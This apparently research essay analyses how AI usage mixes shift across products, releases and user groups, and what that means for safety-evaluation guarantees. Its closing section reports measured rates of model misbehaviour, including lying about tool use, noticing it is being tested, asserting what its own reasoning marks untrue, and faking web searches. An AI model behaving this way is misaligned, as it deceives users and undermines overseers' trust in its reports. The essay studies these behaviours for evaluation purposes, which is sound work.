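OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the ChatGPT series with the same labelling instructions and covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The first release drew on 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI added random noise to protect privacy. A use that made up one message in 2,000, the limit in the earlier worked example, would appear in such a sample about 50 times a month. That is enough to detect it, but the list of labels does not include one for it.

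According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), multimedia is the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT and made up 7.8% of messages by the second quarter of 2026. Its share more than tripled in the year to the second quarter of 2025, to over 7%, then grew by about a tenth over the next year. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information were still the three most common topics. In Brazil and Colombia, more than one message in ten concerned multimedia, so the difference between either country and the average country was larger than the change over the second year.

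The same publication argues that people are moving "from asking to doing". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to request a task at work as outside work. This compares two settings, so it doesn't establish a change over time. In the first year of the series, the share of messages requesting a task fell by 11 percentage points. The trend may have reversed since then, particularly in the products for businesses and programmers that the series leaves out.

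### Coding leaves the chat window

Anthropic's Economic Index uses a much finer list. A model matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic found more than 3,000 tasks in Claude.ai, its chat product, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. In a week of February 2026, the top ten made up 19%, as Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of the Index.

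These two figures set a minimum for the distance. The ten tasks that led in November can't have made up more than 19% of conversations in February, because no ten tasks made up more than that. Together they lost at least five percentage points, so the distance across all tasks was at least 0.05 in three months. It may have been far larger, since the top-ten shares don't measure movement among the thousands of smaller tasks.

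Sorting conversations by purpose gives a slightly higher distance of 0.07, because coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this shift to students being on winter break and part to a wave of casual users who signed up around February. The winter break effect should reverse every year. In Anthropic's later data, personal use also rises by almost 15 points every weekend, about twice the 7-point rise here. An evaluator who samples only Tuesday's conversations may therefore learn less about use on Saturday than about use in the following quarter.

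In September 2025, Anthropic described concentration in a few places and a few tasks as typical of new technologies. This suggests that the leading tasks should lose share as more people adopt a technology, and on Claude.ai they did. But on Claude's API, the interface that lets developers build it into their own software, the top ten tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.

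Part of the reason is that programmers moved to other products. Between August and February, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, which carries much of the traffic from Claude Code. The fall in technical help on ChatGPT may have the same cause, since Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had turned to the API and to agents such as Codex. This is arithmetically plausible. If 12 in every 100 messages concern technical help and seven of those move to another product, the remaining five make up 5.4% of the 93 left. Records from ChatGPT alone would then show a decline in technical help even if people were using AI for it as much as before.

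This kind of move matters more for a safety guarantee than a change in the mix of uses within one product, because it puts a familiar task under conditions that the chatbot's tests didn't cover. The blog posts written by an agent are an example.

Anthropic's labels don't capture changes in delegation well. They divide conversations into automation, in which the user hands over a task, and augmentation, in which the user works on it with Claude. Between November and February, augmentation rose slightly in Claude.ai, and automation fell sharply in the API, even as coding agents took up more of the API's traffic. Taken alone, these figures suggest that people were delegating less. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Claude Code splits a job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic's system labels each call as a separate task. It's hard to tell from one call whether anyone is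 supervising the whole job.

### Few new tasks, in a catalogue of old jobs

The March edition contains the most direct evidence that few new uses are still appearing. Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier sample, and far fewer tasks were new than in the previous edition. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%.

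This is good evidence that people weren't quickly starting to use Claude for new kinds of office work, at least during a quarter in which Anthropic released a stronger model. But O*NET catalogues jobs that people already do, so if someone starts using Claude for a purpose that no occupation includes, the classifier still has to assign it to the nearest one. The list is also finite, so the number of new tasks would have fallen eventually whatever people did with Claude.

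Two existing groups of automated tasks, sales outreach and trading, at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. Sales outreach included researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and trading included monitoring markets and proposing specific investments. An evaluator could have listed both in advance, but their shares would grow 16-fold in a year if they kept doubling every quarter. Neither is likely to keep up that pace for long, but an evaluator who allows for fivefold growth in any use would still need to check these two well before the year is over.

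Anthropic's own staff use AI in a way that the catalogue would probably miss. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe "meta-work", in which employees build tools to track and monitor their AI agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that such work, which also includes setting up and directing agents, grew from 10% of employees' interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Someone listing uses before agents were common would have had little reason to include meta-work.

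By the spring, a list without meta-work would have missed more than a fifth of these sessions, far above the few percent at most that the earlier worked examples allowed. But Anthropic sells agents and uses them far more than most companies do, so its figure indicates what could happen elsewhere, not what has happened. Meta-work was also already common by autumn 2025, and an evaluator who updated her list then would have seen its share only a little more than double.

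The same study suggests that a specification can list tasks accurately and still be wrong about the conditions of use. By August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A specification that assumed "a person reviews the output" would have been wrong for much of this work, and counting tasks would not have shown the error.

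### Who the users are

The mix of uses also depends on who the users are. In the February sample from Claude.ai, people who had signed up a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Tasks such as AI research and start-up fundraising tended to come from long-standing users, and tasks such as writing haikus and checking sports scores from newer ones.

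Anthropic also found that conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often for people who had used Claude for at least six months than for other users. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about three points, and it rose to four after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation. The failure rate on a listed task therefore depends partly on who is using the system. Many new users arriving at once could raise the overall failure rate by a few points even if they added no new uses.

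This finding calls for caution for two reasons. First, Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Second, people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before six months, which would make the remaining users appear to have gained more skill than they did.

Use of Claude and ChatGPT seems to have become more casual for different reasons. Anthropic points to new users, while the ChatGPT data show existing users changing what they did. A developer who monitored only new accounts might therefore miss changes in how existing users use the system.

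### Conversations, calls and tokens

Anthropic changed the Index's method in the June 2026 edition. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample. Anthropic now samples continuously, includes Cowork alongside chat, and labels each conversation by what it produces, with more than 30 categories of output. The change responds to the growth of long-running agents and probably makes the Index more informative. It also interrupts the series, because the main text now reports kinds of output instead of the share of the top ten tasks. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed the dashboard as last updated on June 26.

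It is hard to set a safety margin from past changes in use, because the old method of counting is likely to stop working in the quarters when use changes most. An estimate based only on comparable editions would omit those quarters and be too low.

A developer could reduce the problem by running the old and new methods on the same month of data. The difference between the results would show how much of an apparent change came from the new method. Keeping a random sample of old conversations, where privacy rules allow it, would be even better, because a new classifier could then label them.

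The measured change also depends on whether we count conversations or tokens. In work-related conversations, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median. Suppose nine conversations in ten are explanations and one builds an app. The app makes up 10% of conversations but about 63% of tokens. If app-building doubles to two conversations in ten, the distance between the old and new mixes is 0.10 by conversations and about 0.16 by tokens.

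The right unit depends on the purpose. Counting conversations works for a promise about how often users get a bad answer. Counting tokens comes closer to measuring exposure to an agent's mistakes, because tokens roughly track how many steps a system takes and errors compound over steps. Counting calls to the model, as in the API data, falls somewhere between the two.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, studied 100 trillion tokens of usage. It found that programming and calls to outside tools were taking up a growing share of the traffic and that prompts were getting longer. One would expect these changes from the spread of coding agents, and a record of consumer chat would miss them. Because the study counts tokens and agents use so many of them, it can't show how many people changed what they do.

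The OpenRouter study also describes a "glass slipper" effect, in which some early users of a model find that it fits their needs and stay with it even after newer models appear. If the first model that can do a job keeps the people who need that job done, and they keep using it for that job, its mix of uses may settle after an early period of change, and testers could then catch up. However, the effect only describes whether people stay with a model, and those who stay can still give it different work.

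### Comparing the prompts themselves

Researchers can avoid categories by measuring how similar two sets of prompts are as text. Seegmiller and Preum did this for ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 2024. Prompts from different periods had a similarity of 0.54. As a check, they also split prompts at random and found a similarity of 0.96 between the two parts. Lists of categories usually lack such a check.

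By this measure the prompts had changed a great deal, much more than the list of topics suggests, since three topics still account for nearly 80% of use. The effect on performance was much smaller. The small models trained on older prompts lost 44% of comparisons, won about 37% and tied the rest, so their losses exceeded their wins by about seven percentage points.

The study's headline figure, a loss rate of 73%, comes mostly from comparisons between user groups and between regions. These comparisons measure differences between people, not changes over time, so the figure is not evidence that use goes out of date.

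These results may not carry over to current systems. The prompts predate the widespread use of agents, and small models may be more sensitive to their training data than large ones. A comparison of prompts also covers only what the user typed. When a coding agent works for half an hour on a single instruction, most of what could go wrong depends on the files and web pages it reads.

### What the records leave out

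Differences between products are larger than most changes over time. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2024–25 sample, while an Anthropic study cited by Chatterji and colleagues put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Part of the gap exists because the Claude figure covers only work. But even among work-related ChatGPT messages, technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10% in July 2025. A developer who estimated its product's mix of uses from another company's could easily be further off than if it used its own mix from a year earlier.

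Both companies' records have gaps where new uses are most likely to appear. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out Codex and the products for businesses and schools makes work and education look less common than they are. Anthropic covers its coding agent and its API, but its records show only the part of a customer's system that calls Claude. The company also warns that AI systems may increasingly interact with each other in ways that simple classifiers can't interpret.

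The ChatGPT study's sample is also likely to be least complete for deliberate misuse, where even a tiny share of use can break a safety guarantee. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, people who gave their age as under 18, conversations that users had deleted, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Most of these exclusions had good privacy reasons, and they probably make little difference to the measured share of writing or recipes. But someone who finds a way to misuse ChatGPT has a reason to delete the conversation, and OpenAI may ban the account if it notices.

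## Whether model and feature releases cause the shifts

Usage records show that the mix of uses has changed, but they don't show why. If capability gains are the main cause, the mix should change sharply when a better model is released and little between releases. An evaluator could then update her list of uses only at each release. If the mix changes mostly between releases, she has to keep monitoring use during those periods.

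### Releases as natural experiments

People are not randomly assigned to get a new model, but its release date is known, so a researcher can project the earlier trend past that date and compare the projection with what happened. Statisticians call this method interrupted time series analysis.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) states that the method assumes nothing else with a similar effect happens at the same time as the release, and that the release does not draw people into or out of the data. The researcher also has to measure use the same way before and after the release, and people have to respond within the period studied.

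That last condition is hard to meet because AI companies release models so often. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts before and after releases. It sets the length of each comparison by the shortest gap between one company's releases, which limits how far neighbouring releases overlap. For OpenAI it uses the second-shortest gap, because o3 and GPT-4.1 came out three days apart.

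People can take far longer than that to change what they do. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates how much text AI had written or heavily edited. The share in consumer complaints began to surge three to four months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, rising from 1.5%, the detector's false-positive rate, to 15.3% by August 2023. Job postings followed after about five months.

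Medical researchers were slower still, according to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which tracks the use of em dashes because chatbots use them heavily. The share of medRxiv preprints containing em dashes stayed at around 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT's release, doubled in 2024, and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. In the paper's statistical model, the slope changed sharply at the release, but there was no immediate jump. A study of only the first few months would have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect on medical writing.

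Over a longer period, other causes could also explain a change in use. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, just as AI-written complaints began to surge, so the surge could be a late response to ChatGPT or a quick response to GPT-4. A jump right after a release is therefore fairly good evidence that the release changed use, but seeing no immediate jump is only weak evidence that it didn't.

### Image generation in ChatGPT

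The clearest jump in the published records involves images. Multimedia's share of ChatGPT messages rose from 2% to just over 7% in the year to mid-2025. Chatterji and colleagues report that much of this rise came in a large spike in April 2025, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image-generation capabilities. The spike faded, but the share stayed well above its old level.

The chart plots a 28-day average, so the true spike must have been sharper than it appears. If the share had jumped overnight from 3% to 9%, the chart would have shown only 4.5% a week later. The annual growth factor of about 3.5 therefore understates the peak, and even a few weeks of failure in April would break a guarantee.

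The release improved ChatGPT's existing ability to create images. OpenAI's labels included a category for this use, so an evaluator could have listed it in advance. But she would have misjudged how common it would be, especially in the weeks when many people were trying it for the first time.

A year later, in April 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. Multimedia's share that quarter was only about a tenth higher than a year before, and OpenAI describes it as having climbed throughout the year to date. Perhaps most people who wanted images from ChatGPT had already started making them. A forecast based on the 2025 jump would have greatly overestimated the change in 2026.

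### Search and Research in Claude

Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025 and Research, a mode for longer investigations online, in April. In its September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic compared conversations from August with samples from the previous winter and early spring. Several tasks had grown quickly:

| Task | Earlier share | August 2025 | Growth factor | Anthropic's suggested cause |
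|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-based research | 0.003% | 0.27% | 90 | Research mode |
| Searching electronic sources | 0.03% | 0.49% | 16 | Web search |
| Developing teaching materials | 0.2% | 1.5% | More than 6 | Adoption by educators |
| Creating multimedia documents | 0.16% | 0.55% | 3.4 | Artifacts, an existing feature for building apps in Claude |
| Writing new code | 4.1% | 8.6% | 2.1 | More reliable models |

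Uses tied to the new features grew by the largest factors, but from very small shares. Writing new code gained 4.5 percentage points, about six times as much as search and research combined. Over the same period, debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, which fits Anthropic's suggestion that users were spending less time fixing the model's mistakes. On these figures, the better model shifted more of total use than the new features did.

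These samples are months apart, so we can't tell from them exactly when usage jumped. Anthropic also released stronger models in the meantime, and its user base broadened. The best evidence that the features caused the growth is how closely the tasks match them, since a general influx of users would be unlikely to increase internet research in particular. Part of the growth may still come from labelling. Once Claude visibly searches the web to answer a question about laptops, a classifier may label the conversation as research, when it would previously have labelled it as shopping advice.

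By the definitions used so far, this growth is still reweighting, because both tasks had a share above zero before the features existed. But a growth factor of 90 makes the usual bound nearly useless, since a measured failure rate of 0.0001 could rise to 0.009. The evaluator would get a tighter bound by assuming that every internet research conversation fails. If no other use grew, the overall rate would then be at most about 0.0028, still 28 times the measured rate.

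Testing on past traffic would probably also have missed internet research, even though it was already a listed use. It made up 0.003% of conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none.

The task itself also changed. Before the spring of 2025, someone who asked Claude to do internet research got an answer from the model's memory or from text they had pasted in. Afterwards Claude read live web pages, which exposed it to prompt injection. Even thousands of old test results for "internet research" wouldn't have measured that risk. But when a new feature causes the shift, the developer at least knows what to test. Anthropic knew months ahead that it was building search and could test it before launch.

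### When a stronger model replaces a weaker one

Fradkin studied three model releases on OpenRouter, using daily token counts for 249 models between January 11 and April 11, 2025. Each new model gained users quickly, and demand for it settled within a few weeks.

The source of those users varied by model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, developers mostly switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell as the new model's rose. Other companies' models showed no obvious change. But when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on February 5, none of its likely rivals lost traffic, and Fradkin suggests that it greatly expanded the market. Rivals also showed no obvious loss of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, though at first it was free and Google limited how much developers could use it.

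The first result is reassuring for anyone with a use specification, because developers who replace an old model with its successor in existing software probably give the new model the same tasks. But Fradkin counted tokens rather than tasks, so his data would not show it if developers had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet quite different work.

Two things weaken the evidence for market expansion. First, OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day during those three months. On a platform growing that fast, a new model can take business its rivals would otherwise have gained, even if their traffic never falls. Second, Gemini 2.0 Flash may have attracted developers to OpenRouter who had been buying Google's models elsewhere. OpenRouter would then have grown without any increase in overall AI use, which Fradkin's second assumption rules out.

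Price is another possible cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash appealed because it was fast and strong for its price, though it wasn't among the best models on capability benchmarks. Its release showed the clearest sign of market expansion, but that expansion may be due more to price than to a capability gain.

Developers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Anthropic also found that the most common tasks on its API tended to be the more expensive ones, and concluded that customers weren't very sensitive to price. But this finding compares different tasks, and expensive tasks may be popular because they are worth more, so it doesn't establish what customers would do if the price of the same task halved. Fradkin notes that answering this would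 take price changes within a single model. Lower prices could plausibly have caused growth in cheap, high-volume uses, but price is a poor explanation of why so many programmers chose Claude.

Two Economic Index samples provide a rough before-and-after test of a stronger model. Anthropic took the first in November 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4.5, and the second in February 2026, as Opus 4.6 came out. Hardly any new tasks appeared between the two samples, though three months may be too short for people to find the uses that Opus 4.5 made possible.

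### Old habits and fresh exploration

People might carry their habits over to a new model or start exploring again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines this in logs from a public chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The site offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added GPT-4 in October 2023 with the same interface, so users who switched saw little difference except the model.

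In each conversation, the researchers separated what the user asked for from the wording around the request, such as "please" or "can you". After about five sessions, the average user had settled on two to four ways of asking, and kept to them across very different tasks.

The switch to GPT-4 disrupted users' prompting habits and led them to explore again, at least for the first few sessions. Among 246 users who had more than three sessions with each model, the last few GPT-3.5 prompts were worded very similarly. The first few GPT-4 prompts differed from these earlier prompts about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from each other.

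The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Wording drifts over time, and prompts on either side of a switch are further apart in time than prompts within one short run. A fairer baseline would compare each user's last five GPT-3.5 prompts with the five before them. Users also chose when to try GPT-4, and some may have switched because they had an unusual task.

Unlike the number of ways people worded their requests, the number of different kinds of request grew in almost a straight line, at roughly two new kinds for every three sessions. After 20 sessions, the fitted curves give an average user about 14 kinds of request but only three or four ways of wording them. Few of the study's 7,955 users switched models, so new models can't explain much of this growth. Most of these requests were new only to the person making them, and the developer had probably seen many like them. But Zhu and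 colleagues' findings make it unlikely that people wait for a release before they try something different.

### Longer turns without a jump

The best-known evidence against jumps in usage at model releases comes from Claude Code. Anthropic tracked the 99.9th percentile of turn length, the time that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic argues that turn length would have jumped at each launch if autonomy depended only on capability. It suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent, giving it more ambitious work and benefiting from daily product improvements.

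Capability could still determine how fast use changes over longer periods. A rise from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months is a doubling about every four months, which is close to the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons. The two measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence. But the rates should also match if better models kept raising the limit and users took a few months to make use of each gain.

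Turn length is also a poor measure of a sudden capability gain. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent that splits work among several copies of itself takes even less time. If users give a new model harder jobs, which take longer, the two effects can cancel out, leaving turn length unchanged on the day of the release.

After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although the models hadn't got worse. Anthropic's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain the decline even if nobody changed their behaviour. If newcomers sent half of all turns and never let the agent run for long, turns of over 45 minutes would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the 99.9th percentile would drop to a length that the older users exceed once in 500 turns. Anthropic also suggests that people switched from hobby projects to narrower work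 tasks after the holidays.

The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. That rebound would be the kind of jump Anthropic says is missing. But the chart plots a seven-day average, and Anthropic published it on February 18, about two weeks after the release, so there is very little data to show a rebound. Anthropic describes only the decline.

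There is some direct evidence that trust grows with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

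However, the data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, someone had to average about five a day. People who used it that heavily may have been inclined to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from users eventually changing a setting they had never liked.

Chat records also don't show whether model releases caused the shifts. Between the winter of 2024–25 and August 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%. Anthropic checked that neither a change in the mix of tasks nor its new classifier explained the rise, though the new classifier did label somewhat more conversations as automated. Anthropic suggests that models had improved or that people had learned to delegate, but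 it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The same model in two products

Comparing products avoids some of these problems because researchers can hold the model fixed. Anthropic (2026) did this in its June comparison of Claude Code with chat and Cowork. Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher on a five-point autonomy scale, and scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output.

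The gap between Claude Code and Anthropic's chat and Cowork products shrank by less than a third, to 0.26 points, when Anthropic looked only at conversations that used its weaker Sonnet models. Claude Code's use of better models therefore doesn't explain most of the gap, although Opus, Anthropic's stronger line, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

That doesn't prove the product caused the remainder. People choose Claude Code when they want to delegate a job and chat when they want to discuss it. If Anthropic moved a random group of chat users to Claude Code, they might keep correcting every draft. For an evaluator, the difference matters more than its cause, because test results from one product don't describe the other, even when the same model runs both.

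### Deployment overhang

Deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy that users give them. Anthropic thinks the gap is large, partly because the longest turns kept getting longer between model releases. Its other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff figures are less convincing because better models or more skilled users could produce both changes, even if users had already been giving models as much autonomy as the models could handle.

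Anthropic warns that METR's estimates of what models can do aren't directly comparable with the length of turns in Claude Code. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasts about 42 minutes. The gap looks enormous, but the first figure is the time a person would need, and the second is the time the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person could finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, and its longest turns would then show no overhang. The two figures therefore can't be used to work out how many months users are behind.

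In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that adoption lags capability. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products, and from the still slower change in how people and organisations work. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

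AI has so far spread quickly by historical standards. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farm households after it reached the cities, and personal computers took about 20 years to get into most homes. In the US, the share of employees who say they use AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years, according to figures Anthropic cites, though these people may only be using a chatbot to edit their emails. The lag Narayanan and Kapoor describe is in reorganising work. The slow spread of AI-assisted writing in medicine suggests that even a simple use can take years to become common in a cautious profession.

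If a model's new abilities don't change most of its use in the first week, evaluators have time to catch up. A developer can watch early users, add their tasks to the list and test them before other users take them up.

An overhang can lead to changes later without any release. For example, people might limit an always-on agent to five intervening tasks because they don't yet trust it with more. If, a year later, they let the same agent take on ten, its flag rate would more than double. A developer who retests only when a new model comes out would miss the change.

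Such changes can also be sudden. An employer that has kept agents out of its systems for a year may approve them for all its staff in a single day, or a company may change its product so that the agent no longer asks for approval by default. In both cases, the model would already have been capable of the work. A gradual build-up of users' experience can matter too. If users with 750 past sessions went from running a tenth of Claude Code's sessions to running half, and all other users were new, the share of sessions without manual approval would rise from about 22% to 30%.

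A developer can test before any of this happens, because the overhang consists of things the model can already do. OpenAI measured its agents with both five and ten intervening tasks, so its results already cover customers who move from five to ten. Developers could likewise test a coding agent working for hours without approval, even while most users still read every change. This is harder for kinds of work that people haven't yet thought of delegating, because a tester can lengthen a job more easily than guess what it will be.

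## How well later use and behaviour have been predicted

Some researchers have predicted what people would use AI for, and others have forecast how often a new model would misbehave. We can now compare several of these predictions with what happened. The predictions about use come mostly from economists, who wanted to know which jobs AI would affect. Their lists of tasks that AI could help with also give evaluators much of what they need to specify uses.

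### Rating job tasks in 2023

The best-known list comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2023. They rated the tasks in O*NET, the US catalogue of job tasks, by whether a language model could help a worker finish them at least twice as fast. A task scored 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

Anthropic compared these ratings with the use of Claude recorded in four editions of its Economic Index. Tasks with a score of 1 made up 68% of use, and tasks with a score of 0 made up 3%. The remaining 29% had a score of 0.5, and the ratings would have missed that use if they hadn't allowed for software that developers had yet to build.

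In total, 97% of use fell within the set of tasks that Eloundou and her colleagues thought feasible. That is a high hit rate, but the set was very broad, including 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration. A computing task picked at random would have fallen within it nearly as often, and Claude's users do a lot of programming. The ratings did rule out most physical work, but few people would have expected a chatbot to do that.

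Many tasks on the list have also seen little use. By Anthropic's measure, which gives half weight to tasks that people do together with Claude, Claude covered 33% of the work in computing and mathematics. Anthropic had never observed Claude authorizing drug refills and giving pharmacies information about prescriptions, a task with a score of 1, though it agreed that a language model could speed it up. The ratings had no dates, so a lack of use so far can't prove them wrong. Extra entries like the drug refill task do little harm in a list for safety testing.

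The 3% of use outside the list is more of a problem. In the earlier worked example, a strict guarantee required unlisted use to be no more than 0.05% of the total if the system might fail on all unlisted use. Some of the 3% may be mislabelled conversations, but even a tenth of it would exceed that limit.

### How much use each job would see

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, tested the ratings on another company's product, using 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to some of O*NET's 332 broader work activities. The researchers then scored how far AI applied to each occupation, based on which of its activities appeared in the conversations, how often Copilot completed the task and how much of the activity it could handle.

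The employment-weighted correlation between these scores and the 2023 ratings was 0.73, so the ratings account for about half of the variation in scores between occupations. The raters underestimated how relevant AI would be to some occupations, including proofreaders and software developers. Earlier predictions had linked AI strongly to well-paid jobs, but in the Copilot data the correlation with wages was only 0.13.

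Tomlinson and colleagues counted an activity as present only if it made up at least 0.05% of use, the same share of unlisted use that the strict guarantee could allow. Their test therefore shows whether the ratings identified common uses, but it leaves out the rare ones that matter most for severe failures.

AI exposure ratings are much worse at predicting how much AI is used in each occupation than at predicting how occupations rank by use. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven of these ratings with the use of Claude in 586 occupations, using data that Anthropic released in March 2025. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64 for the occupations' ranks, but between 0.22 and 0.36 for their actual shares of use. No rating explained more than 13% of the variation in those shares.

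Most of the difference comes from programming. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of use, far more than any measure implied. Payroll clerks, legal secretaries and data entry workers used Claude less than predicted. Adhikari suggests that their work is tied to rigid software and compliance rules, while programmers already work in text and code. Part of the mismatch may also arise because an occupation's share of use depends on how many people work in it, which the ratings don't take into account.

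Of the seven measures, the score from the Copilot study had the lowest rank correlation with the use of Claude, at 0.49, even though it was based on real conversations. The 2023 ratings had a correlation of nearly 0.60. So records of one chatbot's use predicted the use of another no better than informed guesses did. This fits the earlier finding that products differ more from each other than most of them change in a year.

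Results from surveys of workers are similar. The investment firm Apollo (2026) cites a US survey by Bick and colleagues in which such measures explain about half of the variation in who adopts AI, and differences between individuals account for much of the rest. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) introduces an index that explains AI use in a British survey better than older indices do. A worker whose job scored one standard deviation higher was 12 percentage points more likely to report using AI, and the older indices added nothing significant. But the survey dates from 2023–24 and the index from 2025, so the index explained AI use after the fact.

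An evaluator can use a good ranking to decide what to test first, but reweighting test results requires the actual shares, which the ratings predict poorly.

### Uses that no job contains

Ratings of job tasks also leave out most of what people do with chatbots. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products over two weeks in April 2026. More than 86% of the conversational interactions were unrelated to work.

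Iscenko and colleagues compared these conversations with the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days. The time people spend on an activity strongly predicted how often they asked AI about it. An evaluator who used the survey as a list of uses in 2022 would have had a category for almost everything, but she would have got some of the shares badly wrong. Questions about government services and civic duties were almost 20 times as common as the time spent on them would imply. If she had weighted her tests by time, and no other use grew faster, she would have had to allow for a failure rate up to 20 times the one she measured.

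A catalogue of what people do leaves out uses of AI that have no human counterpart. One example is the meta-work at Anthropic, in which employees build tools to track their AI agents. Another would be an agent that spends each night rereading every email a company has ever sent to look for broken promises. No company would pay a person to do that, so it would not have been among the tasks that raters were given.

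Such uses wouldn't be counted as misses either. Anthropic's classifier would probably put the nightly agent under something like reviewing correspondence, which the ratings cover. The classifier in the Copilot study could label a conversation as matching no work activity, but that conversation would then be left out of the comparison. The 3% of Claude's use outside the list is therefore not an estimate of how much use was unlisted.

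Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET may lag behind current work and omits tasks outside paid jobs. They also cite research showing that most people today work in occupations that arose in the past century because of new technology. A list of jobs from the 1920s would have been a poor guide to how computers would be used. But those occupations took decades to appear, and a specification for an AI model usually has to last only until the next release.

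### Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation predicts how an unreleased model will behave by replaying recent conversations through it. This measures the new model's failure rate for each use directly, on the old mix of uses. The mathematical bounds described earlier assume that these rates stay the same, but a new model changes them.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Another model graded the last reply in each conversation, both in the replays and in real traffic. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but any kind of misbehaviour it can't recognise would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome.

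Errors in this test are ratios. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 20 and a forecast of 5 are both wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The paper's results for GPT-5.4 agree with that median and show how much the forecasts varied:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
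|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Noting in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using web search as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools more than tripled, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. The forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21 is in the last row, for what the researchers call calculator hacking. It predicted a large fall, but the behaviour became three times as common.

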